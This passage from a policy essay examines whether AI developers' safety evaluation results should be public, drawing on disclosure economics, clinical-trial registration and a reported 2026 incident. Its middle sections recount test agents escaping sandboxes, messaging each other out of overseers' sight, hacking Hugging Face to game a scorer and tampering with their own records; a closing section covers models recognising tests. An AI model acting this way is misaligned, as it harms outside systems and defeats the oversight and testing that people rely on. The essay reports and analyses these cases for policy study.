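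An auditor also cannot easily be anonymous to the developer, which has to give her access to the model or its documents. In Illinois, the developer may even require auditors to read the documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. A law could hide her name from the public, but this would not protect her from the developer, the party most likely to punish her. Illinois instead requires the audit report to list everyone who worked on it. The grounds for redaction do not obviously cover names, so the list will probably be public. Outsiders could then look for conflicts of interest, which defendants before Peru's faceless judges could not do. Being named could also make an auditor cautious if she hopes to work for another developer.

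Keeping her findings secret would not protect her from the developer, which sees them before anyone else. Secrecy might leave her worse off, since outsiders who never saw a critical report could not connect it with the loss of her contract.

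## Whether AI evaluation results should be public

The state laws let a developer summarise its own test results and withhold the details. Supporters of publishing the figures and conditions of each test expect outsiders to use them to check safety claims, compare companies and notice broken commitments. Opponents worry that hackers, blackmailers and officials with a grievance could misuse them, and that developers might retaliate against evaluators whose findings embarrass them. When California passed SB 53 in 2025, there was little evidence for either view. Since then, a watchdog has accused OpenAI of breaking the law, and AI agents that OpenAI was testing have broken into another company's systems.

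### The case for publication

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends California's approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, serious harm may come first. Under SB 53, companies choose their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, government bodies check the claims, and later laws can draw on what those bodies learn. This is a strong argument for showing the evidence to someone who can check it, but that could be a regulator rather than the public.

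Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, goes further. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. In a statement that OpenAI (2026) published with its first account of the attack, he said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His business depends on openly shared models, which gives him a reason to favor openness, but another company's testing had also just harmed it.

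Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, is more concerned with broken promises. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks SB 53 requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and stick to it. A company that writes its own rules has little excuse for breaking them, but outsiders can tell whether it broke them only if they know both the rules and what the company did.

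### How much developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey and scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main model. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford HAI, a university institute that helped publicise the results, the two companies shared nothing about their models' risks or what they do to reduce them.

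Practices changed less than the fall suggests, because the researchers revised their criteria and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their models. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

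The index also covers much more than safety tests, including training data and environmental impact. Companies earn points for disclosing information whether it is favourable or not, so IBM's score doesn't mean that its models are safer. Because the index came out in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, it can't show whether the law has helped. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, as one would expect when disclosure is voluntary.

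In 2025, several developers published their reports late or not at all. Google made the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, describing it as experimental, and published a report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card and said the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August. All three companies had signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul the year before. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish the report by the time they release the model, so a company that publishes three weeks late could now be fined as well as criticized.

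The best-known accusation under SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not taken the precautions its own safety framework required. OpenAI held that those precautions applied only to a model with enough autonomy. The group replied that OpenAI couldn't prove GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release, Fortune reported.

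OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but no penalty seems to have followed. Publication helped the Midas Project, an outside group, notice a possible breach by comparing what OpenAI had promised with what it said about the model. But it did not settle the dispute, which would have required an agreed definition of autonomy and a test result that someone else could check.

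### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The models ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) as agents, which are programs that can take a series of actions by themselves. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Its agents found that they could leave one another messages in Artifactory, a store of software packages, and reach the internet through it. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the research organisations METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 agents that used Artifactory to exchange messages, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

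OpenAI had several warnings. The table below combines Forlini's account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission and use the message board | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity | On-call staff, who let the evaluation continue |
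| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after Artifactory breaks down, then rebuilds it | Incident leaders, who don't know about the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected | OpenAI still doesn't know its agents did it |
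| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Hugging Face and the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report that includes the earlier warnings | The public |

The first known unauthorised access to the internet was on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack. A duty to publish evaluation results, at least in the form the states have adopted, would probably not have prevented the attack. A developer publishes a transparency report when it releases a model, and OpenAI never released this one. The behaviour the team saw in May was also a side effect of training, not a safety test result, and the people who most needed to know about it worked elsewhere in OpenAI.

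A private warning could have helped Hugging Face and the customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, whose application the agents took over on 9 July. Neither needed OpenAI's test scores. According to a Reuters explainer carried by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation under American law to disclose it if there is no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors. SB 53 might not have required a report either, because nobody was hurt. But its exception for models that deceive their developers might have applied, since the agents tampered with records of their own actions.

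One test result might have served as a warning. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and ExploitGym's developers suspected that some were impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An outside expert might have questioned giving agents so much computing time to attempt tasks with no known solution. But OpenAI made the connection only after the attack, and outsiders might have missed it too.

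#### What outside investigators corrected

Independent scrutiny was more useful afterwards. OpenAI announced in July that the models had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers from its database. METR and Redwood studied about 1,300 agent transcripts and found that the agents could already produce an answer to any task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had obtained by cheating. The attack was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer.

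The models targeted the scorer as well as the answers, so hiding the answers better is not enough. Developers who run such tests have to protect the scorer too.

METR and Redwood could correct the account because OpenAI gave them the transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. But OpenAI asked them to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July, so the two groups could not investigate why OpenAI's staff had missed the earlier warnings. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report left out the instructions it had given the agents, which makes it harder to judge how much those instructions contributed. Hugging Face's report was shorter but included lines of code and evidence from its systems.

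#### Later disclosures and the California lawsuit

Over the following months, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September OpenAI published a policy for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

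By then several states were investigating. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. California served its own subpoena around the end of September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity risks. The state sued the company on 16 November.

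The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of endangering the public and misleading it about its safeguards. It alleges that OpenAI's agents also broke into other systems, including foreign government databases of sensitive health information, and says OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In late July, OpenAI had mentioned only "a small number of cases", besides Hugging Face, in which models had used exposed passwords or keys to enter accounts on other services. The two statements may cover different kinds of incidents, and OpenAI was still reviewing its records in July. But the July statement gave no indication that the total might be so high.

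No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be singling out his company over a problem every major laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and would continue to work with the attorney general.

The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other laws, so the state could still invoke a breach of SB 53. To argue deception, the state relies heavily on what OpenAI told the public about its monitoring and its secure test environments. The state would have had a harder time accusing the company of misleading its customers if OpenAI had made those promises only in a confidential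 filing.

### Hackers

The most common objection to publishing evaluation results is that attackers will learn from them. How much they learn depends on what the developer publishes. Suppose a developer reports that its model completed 15 of 40 hacking tasks with its safeguards off. A criminal learns that the model could be useful to him, which he probably guessed already. If the developer also publishes the wording that got around the safeguards, the criminal can use that wording to get the model's help.

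In the Hugging Face case, some of the models under test misused published test material. They found the public research paper and code for ExploitGym online and used them to work out how to obtain answers without solving the tasks. They also read how the public version of the scorer checked answers, which led them to think their own answers would fail. This material explained how the test worked, not how any model had performed. There seems to be no recorded case of a human attacker using a developer's published evaluation results, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because attackers rarely explain where they got their ideas.

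Developers can redact the dangerous details or delay publication until they have fixed the weakness, as the software industry already does. OpenAI told the company that makes Artifactory about the flaws its agents had found, and OpenAI's technical report on the attack contains no code. But redaction requires readers to trust the developer's judgement about what is dangerous. OpenAI could have left out the code because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

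Delay protects less as time passes. If attackers have a 1 per cent chance each day of finding a weakness by themselves, the chance that they have found it after 90 days is

1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.6

Delay is therefore most useful when the developer uses the time to fix the problem. It also makes the results much less valuable to everyone else. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and was testing GPT-5.6 Sol by July, so a report delayed by six months might describe a model that most customers had stopped using.

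Developers can also publish their results but keep part of the test private, so that models can't be trained on it. Outsiders then can't repeat the full test and have to rely on the developer or an evaluator with access.

### Blackmailers

Criminals have already tried to use a disclosure rule as leverage. In November 2023 a ransomware gang known as ALPHV or BlackCat reported one of its victims, MeridianLink, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The gang said it had stolen data from the company, which sells software to banks and credit unions, and complained that MeridianLink had failed to disclose the theft within four business days. It posted images of the complaint online while demanding payment.

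The complaint had little legal force. The four-day rule did not take effect until the following month, and the deadline runs from when a company decides that an incident matters to investors, not from the theft. MeridianLink said it had found no evidence that the intruders had reached its main systems. Filing the complaint also meant that the gang could no longer threaten MeridianLink with it. But like the association member who takes revenge on the dues collector, the gang may have filed it to put pressure on its next victim.

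Suppose an AI developer has kept a damaging result secret. Let *D* be what the company would lose if the public learned of the result, and *F* the penalty for illegally hiding it. A blackmailer can threaten a company that had no duty to publish with a loss of *D*. If the company broke a duty to publish, he can threaten it with

D + F

The duty therefore gives blackmailers more power over companies that break it, though none over those that publish the result.

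In the earlier example, a bad result would delay a release and cost the company $20 million. California's maximum penalty for one violation would raise the blackmailer's leverage only to $21 million. For a company with worldwide turnover of $10 billion, a European fine of 3 per cent could add as much as $300 million, raising the leverage to $320 million. Heavy penalties give companies a stronger reason to publish, but also make those that don't easier to blackmail.

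Confidential reporting gives only partial protection against extortion. A company that has reported a result to the regulator no longer has to fear a penalty for hiding it, but can still lose $20 million if the public finds out. A company that lawfully redacts a result is in the same position. Even an innocent company may pay to avoid a false complaint, because a groundless investigation still costs money and frightens customers.

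Nobody seems to have documented an attempt to blackmail an AI developer over evaluation results, but the opportunity exists. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. A human intruder with the same access might also find unpublished test results.

An employee who reports a hidden result to the attorney general may damage the company as much as a blackmailer would, but she isn't committing extortion, because she doesn't demand anything in return for keeping quiet. A regulator could make blackmail less profitable by promising a lower penalty to companies that come forward when someone threatens them. That would also lower the expected penalty for hiding a result.

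### Governments

Officials could also use disclosed results to press a company to change lawful practices. The leading American case is *X Corp. v. Bonta*. A 2022 California law required large social media platforms to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories. He had to publish the reports. X, formerly Twitter, argued that the law's real purpose was to pressure platforms into removing lawful posts that the state disliked.

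In September 2024 a federal appeals court found that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment because it compelled companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. California agreed in a settlement the next year not to enforce it. The court didn't need evidence that the state had already pressured a platform over its reports, so the case is evidence that judges take that risk seriously, but not that such pressure has worked.

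AI companies have begun to challenge disclosure laws too. In December 2025 xAI sued over a California law that requires developers to reveal what data they used for training, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). That case doesn't concern safety tests. The number of hacking tasks a model completed is a fact and has little in common with an opinion about hate speech. A developer's explanation of why completing 15 of them is an acceptable risk is more like such an opinion. Results from a test of political bias would be even more sensitive, because a government might want particular answers.

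Requiring only figures would reduce this danger, but readers often most need a company's reasons for accepting a risk to judge its decision. Confidential reporting doesn't help, because the government reads the reports. It may make matters worse, since an official who privately presses a company over a confidential result is less likely to face public objections than one who does so over a published result.

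Extortion has to be distinguished carefully from ordinary law enforcement. Any lawsuit threatens a company with harm to change its behaviour, so a broad definition of extortion would include every prosecution. Pressure is legitimate if the authority is enforcing an existing law, says openly what it wants and has to persuade a court when the company objects. It looks more like extortion if an official threatens a company with an unrelated investigation or the loss of a contract over a lawful choice.

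California's suit against OpenAI appears to fit the description of legitimate pressure. The attorney general used OpenAI's publications, including an October report that the company's internal agents could disable monitoring. But his demands concern conduct that he says was unlawful, and OpenAI can contest them in court. If the state singled OpenAI out, as the company claims, the suit could be unfair without being extortion. There seems to be no documented case of a government using AI evaluation results to punish a lawful choice.

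Public pressure can also rest on a misunderstanding. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the experimental model in the Hugging Face attack as one OpenAI had released. OpenAI had said in July that the model was an internal prototype, so a rule about releasing models would not have covered it.

### Developers and their critics

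The remaining danger is to people who publish unwelcome findings. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, many of which had criticised its plan to restructure its for-profit business. The subpoenas were part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the plan. The recipients included the Midas Project and Encode, an advocacy group that had supported SB 53.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home while he was having dinner. The subpoena asked for his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Johnston said OpenAI had asked the Midas Project for a list of everyone it had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

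Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had involved itself in the case by filing a brief on Musk's side. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were working with Musk, who owned a competitor. Kwon described the subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. Both groups denied that Musk had funded them.

OpenAI's explanation fits its questions about Musk and money better than its questions about a state bill. But a judge can limit a subpoena, and OpenAI did not publicly offer to withdraw one in return for silence. The subpoenas were therefore legal pressure, possibly excessive, and outsiders can't establish whether OpenAI also meant them as retaliation. They did not silence the Midas Project, which a few months later accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Other groups may have decided to keep quiet, but there would be no record of that.

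The dispute was about corporate structure and legislation, not safety tests. An evaluator is in a weaker position than an advocacy group because she needs the developer's permission to do her work. Publication increases the risk to her, since a critical finding does the developer more damage when customers and journalists can read it. But there seems to be no documented case of a developer cutting off an evaluator for publishing results. METR praised OpenAI for giving it the transcripts in the Hugging Face case and called this an "excellent precedent".

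That case does show how a developer can limit criticism without threatening anyone, by choosing what an evaluator may examine. One remedy is to publish the terms of each engagement, as OpenAI said METR and Redwood would do. Readers can then see that a report covers only one week in July, and can ask why if the next one covers less. Publishing the terms takes almost no effort, but it exposes a restriction without removing it. A legal right of access would do more, but somebody would have to decide which evaluators can be trusted with a dangerous model, and a careless choice would create the security risk that redaction is meant to avoid.

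Evaluators could instead report only to a regulator. A developer would have less reason to punish an evaluator for a finding that customers never saw, though it would still have some reason if the regulator could impose penalties. But outsiders would be less likely to notice if the developer stopped working with the evaluator.

### Relying on the regulator alone

California's inquiry is an early example of how confidential reporting can go wrong. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages describing some of the incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If he is right, even an authority with the legal power to demand information and a well-publicised reason to do so could not get a full list of incidents in the weeks before it sued.

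A duty to file specific results on a fixed schedule would be harder to evade than a general request, since the regulator would at least know when something was missing. The regulator would also need staff who could recognise a misleading result. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that METR and similar groups told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If a developer stated that it monitors its tests continuously, a regulator might accept this without asking who or what does the monitoring.

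The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that Bonta's office also encouraged anyone with relevant information to contact it, saying that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". The owners of other systems that OpenAI's agents entered are among the people most likely to have such information, but many of them would have had no reason to check their records for the agents until Hugging Face and OpenAI published what had happened.

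## Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing

A duty to publish test results affects only companies that have results to publish. A developer that expects bad news can skip the test and truthfully report that it found nothing. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly for firms that sell risky products. They started from the idea that firms would publish results even without a legal duty.

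### Why silence should give a firm away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the idea with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. He can say as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because anyone can check the box later and hold him to what he said. If he says there are at least six apples, buyers conclude there are exactly six, because if there were seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the true number, even if he has no competitors and will never meet these buyers again.

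The same reasoning applies to a group of firms. The firm with the best test result publishes it to stand out. The best of the remaining firms then has the same reason to publish, and so on until only the worst firm stays silent. Economists call this "unraveling". Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches a similar conclusion about a salesman and a customer, and suggests that the model could also describe a regulated firm and its regulator. The listener should assume that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the speaker should reveal everything. If that is right, a ban on lying is enough and a duty to disclose adds nothing.

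In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and in Milgrom's, the listener can tell when the speaker is withholding something. Neither condition holds if outsiders can't tell whether a company ran a test. A developer that publishes nothing about its model's hacking ability may have a bad result or may never have tested for it.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists other assumptions behind unraveling, including that publishing costs nothing and that consumers understand the results. It notes that restaurants have not usually shown customers their hygiene reports until regulations forced them to. People may also trust silence too much. In a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't.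 Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

### How a duty can stop a firm from testing

Suppose that buyers will pay 50 for a product that nobody has tested. A test costs 5 and is equally likely to go well or badly. Buyers will pay 80 after a good result and 20 after a bad one. If the firm can hide a bad result, and buyers take silence to mean that it ran no test, it can expect to earn

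½ × 80 + ½ × 50 − 5 = 60

by testing, compared with 50 if it doesn't test. It therefore runs the test. If it has to publish every result, testing earns it only

½ × 80 + ½ × 20 − 5 = 45

and it does better to stay ignorant. The good and bad results average out to 50, so a firm that has to publish both has paid 5 for nothing.

Suspicious buyers strengthen the firm's reason to test. If they assume that a silent firm is hiding a bad result, they will pay only 20 for its product. Testing now earns 45 even if the firm can hide bad results, which is less than before but far more than 20. A duty to disclose removes the suspicion, because a law-abiding firm would have published the result of any test it ran. Buyers can then conclude only that a silent firm hasn't tested, so the firm can skip the test and charge 50.

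Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, call it paradoxical that a duty to disclose discourages testing. In their model, a seller will test and disclose the results if free to keep quiet, but will do neither if disclosure is required.

In this example, raising the penalty for hiding a bad result never makes the firm both run the test and publish a bad result. When buyers are trusting, a firm that hides a bad result gets 50 minus the expected penalty. The firm tests and hides bad results if that penalty is below 20, and stops testing if it is above 20.

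#### When some firms cannot test

Buyers often face a mixture of firms, some hiding bad results and others with nothing to hide. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model this by giving each firm its own cost of testing, which buyers can't observe. Suppose half of all firms can test for 5 and the rest can't afford to test. If disclosure is voluntary, two thirds of the silent firms are untested and one third have a bad result, so buyers will pay a silent firm

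⅔ × 50 + ⅓ × 20 = 40

Without a duty to disclose, a firm that hides a bad result looks the same as one that never tested, so both get 40 for their products. The product with the bad result is worth 20, and the untested one is worth 50. Every firm that can test does so, because it expects to earn 55 rather than 40. Buyers learn which quarter of the products are good and overpay for the quarter that are bad. Under a duty to disclose, no firm would test, and buyers would learn nothing about any product.

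Polinsky and Shavell prove that society can be better off with or without a duty to disclose, depending on the circumstances. A duty ensures that buyers see whatever firms know, but firms may know less because they test less. Even under a duty, some firms in their model still test, because knowing the risk helps them set a better price. They are likely to test too little, since each pays the whole cost of its test but receives only part of the benefit. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the information is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition for when a duty does more good than harm.

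### When firms test anyway

A few changes to the example make the firm test even though it has to publish the result.

| Under a duty to disclose | Earnings if it tests | Earnings if it doesn't | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 45 | 50 | No |
| It can fix a bad product for 40 | 55 | 50 | Yes |
| It expects a penalty of 10 for selling an untested product | 45 | 40 | Yes |
| Testing is compulsory | 45 | Cannot sell | Yes |

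Being able to fix the product matters most for AI, because a developer can often add safeguards before release. In the second row, a firm that finds a fault spends 40 to fix it and then sells the product for 80. If it could hide the fault from trusting buyers, it would sell the faulty product for 50 and keep the 40 it would have spent on the repair. The duty therefore gets the product fixed without reducing testing. In this example, the duty discourages testing only if the repair costs more than 50.

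A penalty for ignorance encourages testing if it exceeds the cost of the test. But a court would have to decide which tests a careful company should have run, which is difficult when the danger is new.

The effect of a duty to disclose also depends on the firm's liability for harm. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care in making the product. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms take enough care to avoid paying, so a duty to disclose can still discourage testing. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm, however careful it was. Customers know they will be compensated, so they ignore test results and a duty to disclose makes no difference. The firm still gains from testing, because it can use the results to estimate how much compensation it will pay and to set its price. Strict liability works less well for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay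 more than it owns.

Compulsory testing also restores the condition behind Grossman's argument, because buyers know that the firm has a result. Suspicious buyers will then treat silence as bad news, so a duty to publish is needed mainly to protect trusting ones. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would be desirable if the government could control testing perfectly, but regulators rarely know enough to do that. They cite American rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test how their products withstand a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is toxic.

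### Clinical trials

Medicine has more experience with these rules than any other field. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects, the United States amended its drug laws in 1962 to require companies to show in trials that a new drug works before they can sell it. Companies had to give the results to the Food and Drug Administration, but for decades they could choose which trials to publish.

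*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the regulator's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the medical journals. The regulator judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective. A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, but only 51 per cent had. Unraveling failed here partly because doctors had no list of the trials that companies had run.

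Public registration provides such a list. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients. A 2007 American law requires sponsors to register most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest stage. Sponsors generally have to post the results within a year of completing the trial or face fines of up to 10,000 dollars a day, before adjustment for inflation. If a registered trial has no results after a year, anyone can see that they are missing.

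Many sponsors missed the deadline for reporting results. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson and colleagues, 2015) covered 13,327 trials that probably fell under the law and had ended between 2008 and 2012. Of these, 13 per cent had reported within a year and 38 per cent by the time of the study. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covered 4,209 trials whose results fell due in 2018 and 2019, after the government had clarified the rules. About 41 per cent reported on time and 64 per cent reported eventually. The two studies selected their trials differently, so the improvement is only approximate. The government had not fined anyone by the time of the second study.

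Requiring researchers to register a trial's main outcome in advance may have reduced how often they reported a benefit. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After 2000, when registration was required, only 2 of 25 did. Registration keeps researchers from searching the data for whichever measure looks best. But treatments and research methods also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

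These studies don't show whether the duty to report reduced testing, because they count only trials that somebody ran. The duty is unlikely to have reduced the trials required for approval, since companies can't sell a drug without them. The risk is greater for optional research. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose everything it found.

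### What AI developers have to test

The European Union requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them. California, New York and Illinois come closer to requiring large developers to disclose whatever tests they choose to run, since each developer writes the framework that determines what it assesses.

A developer could exploit this by running a test informally and adding it to the framework only if the result is good. It could also define a risk so vaguely that no particular test is necessary. If the published report mentions no test of, say, whether the model can evade monitoring, a reader can't tell whether the developer ran one outside the framework.

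The economic models may overestimate how far AI developers would cut back on testing. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the product harms the people who buy it, so a bad result reduces sales. Much of the danger that the state laws cover would fall on people who did not buy the product. A customer who uses an AI model to write software may not care that it could help someone else attack a power grid, so publishing that result might reduce sales only slightly. The result could still delay the release or be used in a lawsuit as evidence that the company knew about the danger.

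Developers also have their own reasons to test. A company can't improve how well a model programs without measuring it, and some programming tests also show how well the model could hack. A duty to disclose is more likely to discourage tests with little commercial use, such as tests of whether a model would help make a biological weapon.

There is little direct evidence of how disclosure laws have affected AI testing. California's law has applied only since January 2026, and there is no record of tests that companies chose not to run. Researchers could compare the tests that developers described before and after that date, but a shorter list might mean only that companies had stopped mentioning tests they weren't required to report. The late and missing reports of 2025 don't show whether companies tested less either, because a company can run a test without publishing the results promptly.

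### Tests that are easy to pass

A developer that has to publish something can choose a test that is unlikely to embarrass it. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who choose both the test and whether to reveal the result. Tests sometimes fail to produce a usable result, and a seller who gets a bad result can pretend that his test failed in this way. Buyers learn which test he chose only if he publishes the result.

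Suppose that products are worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that half of all tests produce no result. The seller chooses a pass mark, *t*, and publishes only a pass. Buyers will then pay for a product with no published result

(50 + t²/200) ÷ (1 + t/100)

DeMarzo and colleagues show that the seller ends up choosing the test that minimizes the price of a product with no published result. In this example, that test has a pass mark of about 41, and the price is also about 41. Buyers would learn most from a pass mark of about 62, in the sense that prices would then be closest to true values.

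A pass mark of 62 doesn't last, because sellers can gain by secretly switching to an easier test. Products worth between 43 and 62 would fail at that mark and sell for about 43, the price buyers pay when a seller discloses no result. With an easier test, a seller can prove that such a product is worth more than 43. He loses nothing if it fails, since buyers never find out that he switched. Once buyers expect sellers to switch, an easy test becomes normal. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator could make prices more informative by setting a minimum standard.

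In DeMarzo and colleagues' basic model, sellers have no private knowledge of quality. When the researchers give sellers some, those with good news choose harder tests to set themselves apart. An AI developer confident in its safeguards might likewise invite a demanding evaluator, so a test's difficulty can be informative if readers can judge it.

Judging the difficulty of an AI test requires details that a summary may omit. A model "passes" a test for dangerous abilities by failing to do something harmful, so the developer can make the test easier by giving the model less help. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing each of 40 hacking tasks on any one attempt. With a single attempt at each, it will complete about 4. With ten attempts, its chance on each task rises to

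1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

and it will complete about 26. Both figures are accurate, but a criminal with time to spare would get closer to the second. Withholding software tools or leaving the safeguards on can have a similar effect.

A minimum standard could set the number of attempts and require a run without safeguards, but it would soon need updating. It could also draw effort away from anything it doesn't cover. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work in which firms required to disclose one aspect of quality invest in that aspect and neglect the others.

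Another remedy, borrowed from clinical trials, is to have developers register important tests before running them. A regulator that held the list in confidence would notice if a result never arrived. Developers run too many informal tests to register them all, so the rule would have to cover a defined set, such as the final tests before release. A company could still run the tests privately first and register only those it expected to pass.

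### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which makes the result uninformative even if the developer is honest. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models, scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92.

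A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by one model, o3, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which made testing before release less reliable.

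Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m* of real cases, recognises a share *a* of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. The test will then show a rate of

m × (1 − a)

If the true rate is 10 per cent and the model recognises 80 per cent of tests, the developer will measure 2 per cent. The developer could correct the figure if it knew what share of tests the model recognised, but a model doesn't always mention its suspicions, and those it mentions may be wrong.

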